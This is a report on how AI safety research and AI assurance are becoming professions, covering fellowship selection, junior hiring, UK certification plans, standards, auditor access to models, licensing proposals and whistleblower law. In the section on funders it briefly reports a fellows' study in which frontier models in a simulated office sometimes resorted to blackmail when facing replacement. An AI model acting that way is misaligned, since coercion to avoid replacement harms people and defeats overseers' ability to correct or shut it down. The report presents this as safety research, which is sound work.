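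Adding other information helped only a little. Together, everything in the applications explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. For summer 2026, MATS also offered a test of "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 people took it, and one of the possible results was "Cheated", for applicants who had misused AI tools.

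A fellowship is partly a long work test. Some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

Interviewees also wanted each fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would be a step towards a certificate, and it might well help employers who don't know the mentor, though it would probably give them less detail than they expect. When MATS analysed its mentors' ratings, the separate scores mostly rose and fell together. A fellow whom a mentor liked did well on everything, so the evaluation may amount to one overall mark.

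A well-known fellowship is a credential of sorts. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with better skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS's job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* (2026) describes the organisation's method as "training, credentials, and community".

### More trainees than jobs

If the field has 2,500 workers and grows by 40% a year, it adds about 1,000 jobs. Even if fellows filled all of them, at least half of the year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would not get one. The actual shortfall is somewhat smaller because some people do several fellowships and are counted more than once, and others are students who don't yet want a job.

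Advertised jobs offer little to people without a credential. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 posts that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four posts, were clearly open to people early in their careers, because the title contained a word like "junior" or "fellow" or the advertisement asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46% had senior titles. Most of the rest gave no indication of seniority, so the 6% is a minimum. The share was nearly the same on Anthropic's job board, though most of the jobs there are not safety jobs.

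Some applicants feel misled. In *jenba's quick takes*, a former Google employee called talk of a "desperate" talent bottleneck "deeply misleading" and asked people to stop it.

Employers reply that they lack senior researchers in particular. MATS's interviewees said that these are scarce and that each can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation can therefore have money, open posts and hundreds of good applicants, and still be unable to hire them. That explains the contradiction, but it is little comfort to someone who trained because they were told the field needed people. Medical physics had a similar problem when degree programmes produced more graduates than clinics could supervise. Physics students could at least look up the number of residency places before they enrolled, whereas no one publishes the number of junior AI safety jobs.

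### Managers and people in mid-career

Most fellowships train researchers, but organisations also need people to manage projects, hire staff, run programmes and lead teams. They say these posts are among the hardest to fill. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 study based on 31 interviews, had already found that organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to "Amplifiers", its term for strong communicators and managers.

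Many experienced people trying to enter AI safety from other fields find it hard. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, more than they would have expected for a more senior job elsewhere. Others didn't know which parts of their experience employers would recognise. Fellowships require them to leave their careers for three months with no promise of a job.

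Employers answer that many of these applicants don't know the field well enough to make good decisions in it. A programme manager who can't tell a promising research proposal from a weak one will spend money badly. Some organisations also found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly poorly in trials. This is a fair defence for jobs that involve judging research, but a weaker one for jobs in finance, law and personnel, where organisations already hire people from outside the field without much trouble.

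Training for these jobs is starting to appear. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and another new programme offered 15 to 30 people three months of supervised work on projects such as conferences and recruitment. The research fellowships take far more people.

### A few funders

The courses, the fellowships and many of the non-profit jobs depend on the same few donors. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI safety or ran short of money, there would be fewer training places and, at the same time, fewer of the jobs they lead to. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants, so a small group has a large influence on which research agendas get funded. Grant-makers say they too are short of staff and leave good opportunities unfunded as a result.

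Government institutes and AI companies reduce this dependence because their budgets come from elsewhere. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't rely on a foundation, but it gives a company that builds frontier models a large part in deciding what newcomers study, because Anthropic's staff propose the projects and more than a third of fellows later join the company. Much of the fellows' work is critical of AI models, including Anthropic's own. In one project, fellows tested 16 frontier models from different companies in a simulated office and found that models from every company sometimes resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement. Still, a field funded by a few foundations and the companies it studies has few places for someone both groups think is wrong.

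### Who decides who belongs

AI safety has no formal entry requirements, but informal filters still exclude people, and the people they exclude may never find out why.

The most debatable filter tests applicants' opinions. The summer 2026 application asked people to rank a list of AI risks. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that applicants received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference one, as part of checking whether they were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". In its overview, MATS calls the score a cheap and effective screen.

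MATS has a reasonable case for scoring how applicants rank AI risks. Donors pay it to reduce particular risks, and a brilliant applicant who thinks those risks are imaginary may use the training for something else. But experts disagree about which AI risks matter most, and an applicant with an unusual ranking may have thought harder about it than one who learned the standard answer in an introductory course. The score can't show which of them thought harder. It does predict which applicants mentors will rank, but that doesn't settle the question, because the mentors may share the views behind the reference order.

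AI tools have added another filter that applicants can't see. Language models screened and scored the applications, and MATS found that text seemed to count against applicants when a detector judged it to be AI-written. MATS's overview recommends a clearer policy, partly for fairness.

AI safety research has much looser formal requirements than medicine. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, and Anthropic has taken fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that in the cohort before summer 2026, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 35% of applicants, a master's for 36% and a doctorate for 28%. Anyone can apply in an hour or two, but already knowing somebody in the field helps a great deal.

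### AI and the demand for junior researchers

In its 2024 interviews, MATS found that AI companies badly wanted experienced "Iterators", people who could work quickly through a backlog of experiments. When MATS repeated the interviews in late 2025, organisations still preferred Iterators, but many expected this to change within two to five years, with less demand for juniors who carry out technical work and more for people with research taste, strategic judgement and skill in directing AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought that "Connectors", who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years.

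They attributed this to AI helping senior people more. Some teams at frontier companies said their work had completely changed in three years, and AI agents now build entire software features for them. An experienced engineer can see when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later.

These are impressions from 23 conversations, mostly about technical research, and nobody has measured the change directly. MATS told a reader that it has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. The job figures from June 2026 are consistent with falling demand for juniors, but they come from a single day and could equally reflect the shortage of supervisors, which existed before AI agents could do much research. Repeating the count every few months would help separate the two explanations,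 since a shortage of supervisors should ease as the field matures, while an effect of AI should grow as the models improve.

The interviews may also understate the change, because models have become much better at research since late 2025. An agent that runs an experiment overnight competes with a newcomer who would have spent a fortnight on it. But faster experiments let each researcher test more ideas, and if funding for safety research also grows, organisations may want more people in total. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

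Like medical physics residents, AI safety fellows and junior researchers have done useful work in return for supervision, running experiments their mentors had no time for. If AI agents can do that work for less, mentors will gain little from supervising beginners, and organisations will be tempted to hire only people who have already learned the job elsewhere. These organisations are already short of senior researchers, most of whom started as beginners whom somebody had a reason to supervise.

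## How far has AI assurance come towards being a profession?

AI assurance has more of the formal features of a profession than AI safety research does. Thousands of people in Britain do the work, several associations sell examinations in it, and in June 2026 the British government launched a consortium to prepare for a recognised profession. But practitioners still have no agreed statement of what they must know, and few laws require companies to hire an outside auditor. Even a very good auditor often has too little access to an AI system to judge it.

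### People, processes or firms

The British plan comes from the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy. DSIT worried that buyers could not tell good assurance from bad. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditor. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

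The department considered three remedies:

- Certify or register individuals who show that they have the skills.
- Certify processes, so that a firm could get a quality mark for, say, its method of auditing a system for bias.
- Accredit firms that show they are competent to provide assurance.

DSIT chose to start with individuals. Firms could then show clients that their staff were qualified, and newcomers would know which courses were worth paying for. Assurance firms had reported trouble finding people with the full range of skills. Professional bodies were already asking for registration, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model to copy.

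The other two options, certifying processes and accrediting firms, looked premature. Few firms had adopted the new standards for AI auditing processes, so certifying a process might suggest a consensus that did not exist. Firms also combine processes differently for each client. Process certification can also be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms would mean writing general requirements for very different services, with few standards to base them on.

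Some of these objections apply to people as well, since an examination also fixes one view of good practice. DSIT admitted that it was unclear which combination of skills an assurance professional needs, and it postponed the examination. It thought that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard might be premature, because the market was young and nobody had settled where assurance ends and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work begins. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to introduce certification or registration later. Britain is therefore starting with the code of ethics, the last step in Wilensky's sequence, probably because people can agree on how an auditor should behave before they agree on how to test a model.

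DSIT suggested that certification could begin with auditors, as one specialism within a wider profession. Auditing was more mature than the rest of the market, and auditors provide the independent check that DSIT most wanted to encourage. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that every auditor needs to know about risks, regulation, ethics and the sector where the system operates. But auditing may be two jobs, because those who audit a company's governance also need leadership and strategy skills, while those who test the system need deeper technical knowledge. Firms were training auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and taught little of practical use.

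### What the British figures count

DSIT estimated that the British AI assurance market in 2024 had 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what the companies produce minus what they buy in to produce it). That is an average of about 24 workers per company and £81,000 of gross value added per worker.

The 12,500 employees include people who are not auditors, because the 524 companies cover anyone selling AI assurance goods or services, including software tools. Groves and colleagues put the number of specialised AI assurance companies at around 80. At the average headcount for all 524, those 80 would employ about 1,900 people, which is probably a better guide to how many might sit an auditor's examination in its first years, though AMIA's health informatics certificate drew fewer than 100 people at first from a much larger pool.

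The forecast is less certain than the count. DSIT expected the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. When the consortium was launched, a director of the trade association techUK spoke of six-fold growth over the next decade, to roughly £6 billion. Both are guesses about a young market, but the threefold difference between them matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a qualification.

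### The consortium

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year. BCS lists the other founding members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith serve as independent experts. Companies take part through an advisory group run by techUK.

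Five groups divide the work. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, each has something to deliver in the first year:

1. A framework of skills and competencies, which considers how people could move in from cybersecurity, data science or internal audit.
2. A voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering the people who follow it.
3. A statement of the information that assurance providers need from the companies they assess.
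4. Recommendations on data standards, and on how the British framework should fit with those of the EU and the United States.
5. Recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether it should certify or register its members.

By December 2026 the consortium appeared to have published none of these. *One year on* (2026), the trade association techUK's announcement of its September conference, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way, and noted that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. This pace is not slow by the standards of earlier professions. AMIA's two teams took about a year to write the core content and training requirements for clinical informatics, and they had a grant and a much better idea of what the job was.

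Some of the supporting work has barely begun, and examiners cannot test auditors on measurement methods that scientists have not yet chosen. DSIT had promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, to open in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise as it opened. The National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement as part of the same effort. The centre's first call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, was meant to help it decide which testing problems to take on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

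The consortium also lost its sponsor almost immediately. In the summer of 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting to hear which department the consortium would belong to. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* calls the abolition a mistake that will make AI policy harder to coordinate. The change may not matter much while a committee is writing a code of ethics, but it could matter a good deal in 2027, when somebody has to decide whether the work continues after the first year.

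BCS, a membership body that already registers IT professionals, has an interest in the result. It wants the government to require AI practitioners to register, ideally as chartered professionals, and expects a professional register to be the likely way for people to show that they follow the new code. AMIA had a similar interest in informatics, but a separate medical board decided who passed. The British plan does not yet name a separate body to make that decision, although UKAS, as the national accreditor, could check whichever body certifies people.

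*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four out of five members in a BCS survey wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. However, people who want a certificate may not pay for one, and the survey covered people who had already chosen to join a professional body.

### Fifteen practitioners

The best evidence on what people in the field think is a study by Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation. They interviewed 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025, including auditors, model evaluators, and people who write standards or run certification schemes. The sample is small, and several interviewees had a commercial interest in the field.

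The interviewees agreed that hardly anyone has deep technical, legal and risk management expertise at once, and that a team of specialists does better work than a generalist who knows a little of each. One said they needed people "that can turn legal requirements into technical specifications". Another thought the skills auditors need depend on the claim they are checking and the evidence available.

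If they are right, it may be a mistake to certify individuals before accrediting firms. On this account the competence belongs to the team, so a client would learn more from an accreditor's judgement of the whole firm than from one person's certificate. Hospitals can likewise run prescribing alerts by committee, without a clinical informatician. The strongest argument for certifying individuals is that someone has to notice when the lawyer and the data scientist have misunderstood each other. Groves and colleagues treat that as a separate skill, and a general qualification in assurance could reasonably test it.

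Below this level, interviewees disagreed. Those from financial services thought "audit" had a precise regulatory meaning and objected to loose use of the word, while others found it useful for explaining their services to clients. This disagreement is awkward for a plan that begins with auditors. Interviewees also doubted that one set of skills would cover every kind of AI. Methods for checking a conventional prediction system, such as one that ranks loan applicants, are fairly well established, but language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an assessor has to design and repeat many tests. One practitioner thought the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for other generative models.

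Almost everyone wanted certification, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. Most accepted that government or a national accreditation body would have to back the scheme. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke the rules.

Some interviewees also doubted that experienced people would seek certification. One said that many "in the trenches" already had the expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that this could make a certificate a sign of inexperience, because only newcomers would have one. Clinical informatics avoided this problem by opening its examination first to experienced people, who gave the title credibility. One interviewee suggested something similar for AI assurance, with separate layers of certification for people already in the field and those joining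 it.

Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in modular tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and law, with further modules for sectors like health care. This fits the variety of the work but may not suit clients, who would have to know which modules matter for a given system.

### The certificates on sale

People who want a credential now can choose from several. The two best-known associations have taken opposite approaches to entry.

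The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Anyone may take the exam, which has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to manage it through development and use. Holders must complete continuing education to renew the certificate. It mostly suits in-house staff who run an organisation's AI policies, many of whom come from privacy jobs.

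ISACA, the IT auditors' association, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or an accepted accountancy or internal audit credential. The largest share of the exam's 90 multiple-choice questions concerns how organisations operate AI systems. ISACA is in effect adding AI to an occupation that already has examinations, employers and a code of conduct.

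| | IAPP governance certificate | ISACA audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sit it | Anyone | People with an accepted audit or accounting credential |
| Examination | 100 multiple-choice questions | 90 multiple-choice questions |
| Main use | Managing AI inside an organisation | Auditing AI as an established auditor |

Smaller bodies such as the audit firm BABL AI, the non-profit ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also train auditors and certify them under their own rules. Training companies sell short courses on auditing against international AI standards.

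Reliable counts of certificate holders are hard to find, and would be of little use without pass rates. A multiple-choice exam can test whether candidates know what disparate impact means, but not whether they would spot it in a client's data. One interviewee in the Ada Lovelace study, who had a stake in certification, said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which.

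ISACA's approach may well prevail if buyers mostly want a familiar signature. Abbott's theory would predict something similar, since an established occupation that already has clients can absorb new work faster than a new occupation can form. But the auditors would have trained first in controls and records, and may be slow to question whether a model's test measures anything real.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the firms that certify against it

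Companies can also be certified. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, choose controls, check that the controls work and correct those that don't. An outside certifier audits the management system, issues a certificate and returns for regular checks.

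The company follows the standard, a certification body audits the company, and a national accreditor such as UKAS checks that the certification body is competent. The second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is used for that last check. It adds AI requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including requirements for their auditors' competence. So rules on who may audit AI already exist, but each certification body must apply them to its own staff, and auditors get no title that they could take to another employer.

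Accreditation for this work has started. In September 2025 UKAS was running a pilot for firms that wanted to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. American accreditation came earlier. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited audit firm, had certified Anthropic's AI management system.

A certificate like Anthropic's covers how a company manages its AI, so a customer learns little from it about whether a particular model is safe for a particular use. Practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues were particularly critical of this. Many of the requirements are binary, so an auditor confirms that a process exists without grading how well it works. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. Others found the standard so general that two auditors in the same industry might interpret it differently.

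There is still a case for adopting an imperfect standard. Some interviewees thought it creates momentum, and a company that has to list its AI systems and name someone responsible for each is easier to audit later. But customers may think the certificate covers more than it does. BSI sells a separate service that tests algorithms, models and datasets, which is probably closer to what most buyers imagine when they hear that an AI product is certified.

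### What the law requires

Britain has no general law requiring AI assurance, though 53% of respondents in a poll that Groves and colleagues cite wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they go on the market. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, but it creates less work for independent auditors than one might expect.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Some high-risk systems are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. For these, the AI check becomes part of the product's existing assessment, which often involves a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. The other high-risk systems are those with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or exam marking. Their providers nearly always assess the systems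 themselves, draw up the documents and sign a declaration, so a company selling software that ranks job applicants needs no outside auditor. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, which need a notified body unless the provider has applied official European standards.

These duties will also start later than planned. The rules were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to the products a year later, but the standards companies would need were late. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

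The EU's Digital Services Act has created more immediate demand for audits. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and auditors must have proven expertise and meet rules on conflicts of interest. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that only very large firms could meet the requirements, and that the Big Four accountancy firms had largely taken the market. Strict rules can therefore create demand for assurance without creating a new profession, if an existing one is better placed to meet that demand.

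Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

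The measure is narrow and, as one interviewee told Groves and colleagues, the law doesn't take accuracy into account. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to a perfect 1.0 but be useless to the employer.

Compliance looks poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many employers may not use such tools, and each decides for itself whether its tool counts, so these figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. But that discretion is a large part of the problem. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while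 the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The federal government has no equivalent law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would create jobs for people who can evaluate models, but as civil servants, like aviation and nuclear inspectors. An earlier proposal, the VET AI Act, concerns guidelines for internal and external assurance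 and is closer to the British approach.

Without a legal requirement, assurance firms depend on customers choosing to buy their services. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are writing it into contracts. techUK represents companies that sell these services, but the claim is plausible. An interviewee at a consulting firm told Groves and colleagues that the firm had asked a supplier to get certified. This was hard work, but it also won the supplier business with the firm's competitors. Even so, Groves and colleagues conclude that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. One auditor they interviewed wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027, which would give assurance firms time to train people and give companies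 a reason to prepare.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

A competent auditor can still reach a worthless conclusion if the company controls what the auditor sees. Groves and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for cancer in medical images but misses it in older women. An auditor who has only the company's documents might find a good overall accuracy figure and a signed risk assessment, both genuine. An auditor who can also run the system on other images could discover the failure, but only if they thought to test images of older women separately. With the training data, they could see that it contained few older women and would know to run that test.

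DSIT describes a similar range, from minimal access (documents only) to full "white box" access to the system's inner workings. Depending on the service, an assurance provider may need to know the limits of the system's intended use and have access to its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company monitors and changes it. Testing from outside can easily miss rare failures. If a language model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, an auditor needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

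Companies may refuse to share training data because it is commercially valuable or contains personal information, or because they don't know what an auditor needs and fear handing over too much. Some don't keep the records. *Auditing Work* (2024), an earlier study by Groves and other researchers, drew on interviews with 16 people involved with New York's Local Law 144. The law required an audit but gave auditors no right to the data, and the auditors interviewed described great difficulty in getting it from employers and from the vendors who build the tools.

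The client usually decides how much an AI auditor may see. This is a problem even when everyone is honest, because an auditor who insists on more access may lose the job to one who doesn't. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but company law in many countries entitles them to see their clients' accounting records.

European law gives some auditors and regulators rights of access. Platforms must give their Digital Services Act auditors access to relevant data and premises. Under the AI Act, a notified body may examine training and test data, and may ask for the model itself if other means of checking have failed. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. These rights belong to organisations with a formal role under the law, so most assurance firms would not benefit from them.

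The British government's own AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to share a model for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute relies on companies' goodwill and that its access has been under threat. Some British regulators can demand information from the firms they supervise, and in November 2025 the DRCF, a forum for regulators of digital services, held a session to compare those powers. Private auditors do not have them.

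Technology may remove some of the companies' reasons for refusing auditors access. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software non-profit, have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an outsider can test a model without either side revealing its secrets. An enclave protects confidentiality but gives a company no reason to let the auditor in. Clients could at least use the consortium's information map to see what a proper audit requires, which would make a refusal visible. DSIT had promised to look later for ways to make companies follow such guidelines, and nobody has yet said which department will do so.

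## Would certifying or licensing AI safety workers make AI safer?

Requiring a licence for all AI safety work would probably do more harm than good at present. No examination reliably identifies good researchers, and a licence would shrink a field that is already short of experienced people. The case for licensing is stronger for auditors, whose judgements other people rely on, and for the engineers who approve an AI product for release. Court cases from older professions suggest that a professional code would give engineers who refuse unsafe orders much less protection than some supporters of licensing claim.

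### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has made the fullest case for licensing. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) attributes much harmful AI to bad engineering by people who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. As an example, Sharma cites a review of 62 AI models for diagnosing Covid-19 or predicting its course. The review found none fit for clinical use, but doctors were already using similar tools on patients.

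Sharma would make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a federal licence. The scheme has four main elements:

1. Candidates would study at accredited universities, on courses that include safety and ethics, and would have to show competence before they could practise.
2. A licensing board would decide what counts as AI engineering, and the profession would write detailed standards for it. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to write.
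3. Colleagues or members of the public could report bad work to a tribunal, which could fine an engineer or suspend or revoke the licence.
4. People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with the engineer.

Courts judge professionals accused of malpractice by "customary care", meaning what other experts say a competent practitioner would have done. Applied to AI engineers, this standard would protect those who followed accepted practice and expose those who cut corners to liability. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to demand risky work.

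Sharma exempts people who work in research labs or contribute to open-source projects from licensing, comparing them to physicians who study new treatments but do not treat patients. Much AI safety research would therefore not need a licence. Sharma also wants safety to be part of every AI engineer's job, so most of the people who would need a licence do not currently work on safety.

The argument that licensed engineers could refuse orders rests on comparisons with other professions. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Sharma argues that, similarly, Meta could not force its engineers to openly release a highly capable model if their profession banned such releases. Sharma had earlier written in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that a licensed engineer would hold "the trump card on development decisions".

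### Do professional duties protect people who object?

Sharma gives no evidence that doctors or engineers who refuse an order keep their jobs. There seems to be no study comparing how employers treat objectors with and without a licence, but the well-known cases are not encouraging.

In 1975 Grace Pierce, a physician at the drug company Ortho, objected to working on a diarrhoea medicine for infants because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. After the company took away some of her responsibilities, she resigned and sued, relying on the Hippocratic oath. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal. But Pierce lost, because the court found nothing in the oath that clearly forbade her to continue the research. More detailed standards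 like Sharma's might have helped her, but only if her profession had already decided whether using saccharin this way was acceptable.

A professional duty can even weaken an employee's legal protection. Roger Balla, a company lawyer in Illinois, objected to selling kidney dialysis equipment that he thought was dangerous, and the company fired him. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the state's supreme court would not let him sue for retaliation, partly because the legal profession's rules already required him to report the danger.

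Accountants had licences, a code of ethics and disciplinary boards long before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The professional code was evidently not enough to protect accountants who raised concerns. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had removed a partner from the Enron account after he questioned the company's accounting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the "corporate code of silence" at Enron led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies.

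Sharma's example from engineering is about blame. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people, after an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal is on a design is responsible for all of it. A rule like that probably makes engineers more careful about what they sign, but the example doesn't show what happens to an engineer who refuses to sign.

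A worker's refusal has the most force when the employer can't legally go ahead without a qualified person, as with some radiation treatments that need an authorised physicist. Even then, the employer can look for someone more willing. This would be easy in AI, where experts disagree about so much. Sharma says that an engineer who holds a minority opinion is not guilty of malpractice if responsible experts support that opinion. Unless the profession had explicitly banned the open release of powerful models, a company could give the job to an engineer who honestly thinks the release is safe.

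### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain dangers, whether or not they have a licence. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law offered him little protection, because most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worry AI staff don't involve any.

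Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even when the conduct is legal. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

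California acted first with SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a company for breaking the law, for example by publishing a misleading statement about its safety measures. When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, SB 53 protects only reports from staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk must also be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

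SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. A state task force had recommended covering them. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, it is hard to qualify for protection, and the bill's sponsors bargained with industry in the last weeks before it passed. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

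The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, says the directive covers employees, contractors and suppliers whose contracts come under EU law. They can also report anonymously to the EU's AI Office.

Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, giving an unrelated reason that she disputes. A licence would not have made it easier for outsiders to tell who was right.

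Most of these rules protect people who report a danger, whereas Sharma wants to protect people who refuse to create one. Sharma's idea has its best chance of working under California's labour code, which protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. If professional standards had legal force, the code would protect engineers who refused to breach them. But legislators could achieve the same thing by imposing the standards on companies, which would protect every employee, licensed or not.

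### How licensing affects pay, numbers and quality

Economists have mostly studied licensing in ordinary trades that some American states license and others don't. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) used a national survey to find the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a licence. They then examined pay and employment where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state.

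They estimate that going from no licensed workers to all licensed workers raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. This assumes that states with and without a licence don't differ in other ways that affect the occupation. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) instead compared areas along the boundaries between states with different laws, and found that licensing reduced labour supply by 17–27%. The two results are similar, so the loss of workers is probably real.

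Licensing might still be worthwhile if it improved the work. Kleiner and Soltas inferred quality from what customers were willing to pay. Customers valued licensed work more, but this offset only 80% of the rise in price. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of that loss because their higher wages did not fully make up for the extra training.

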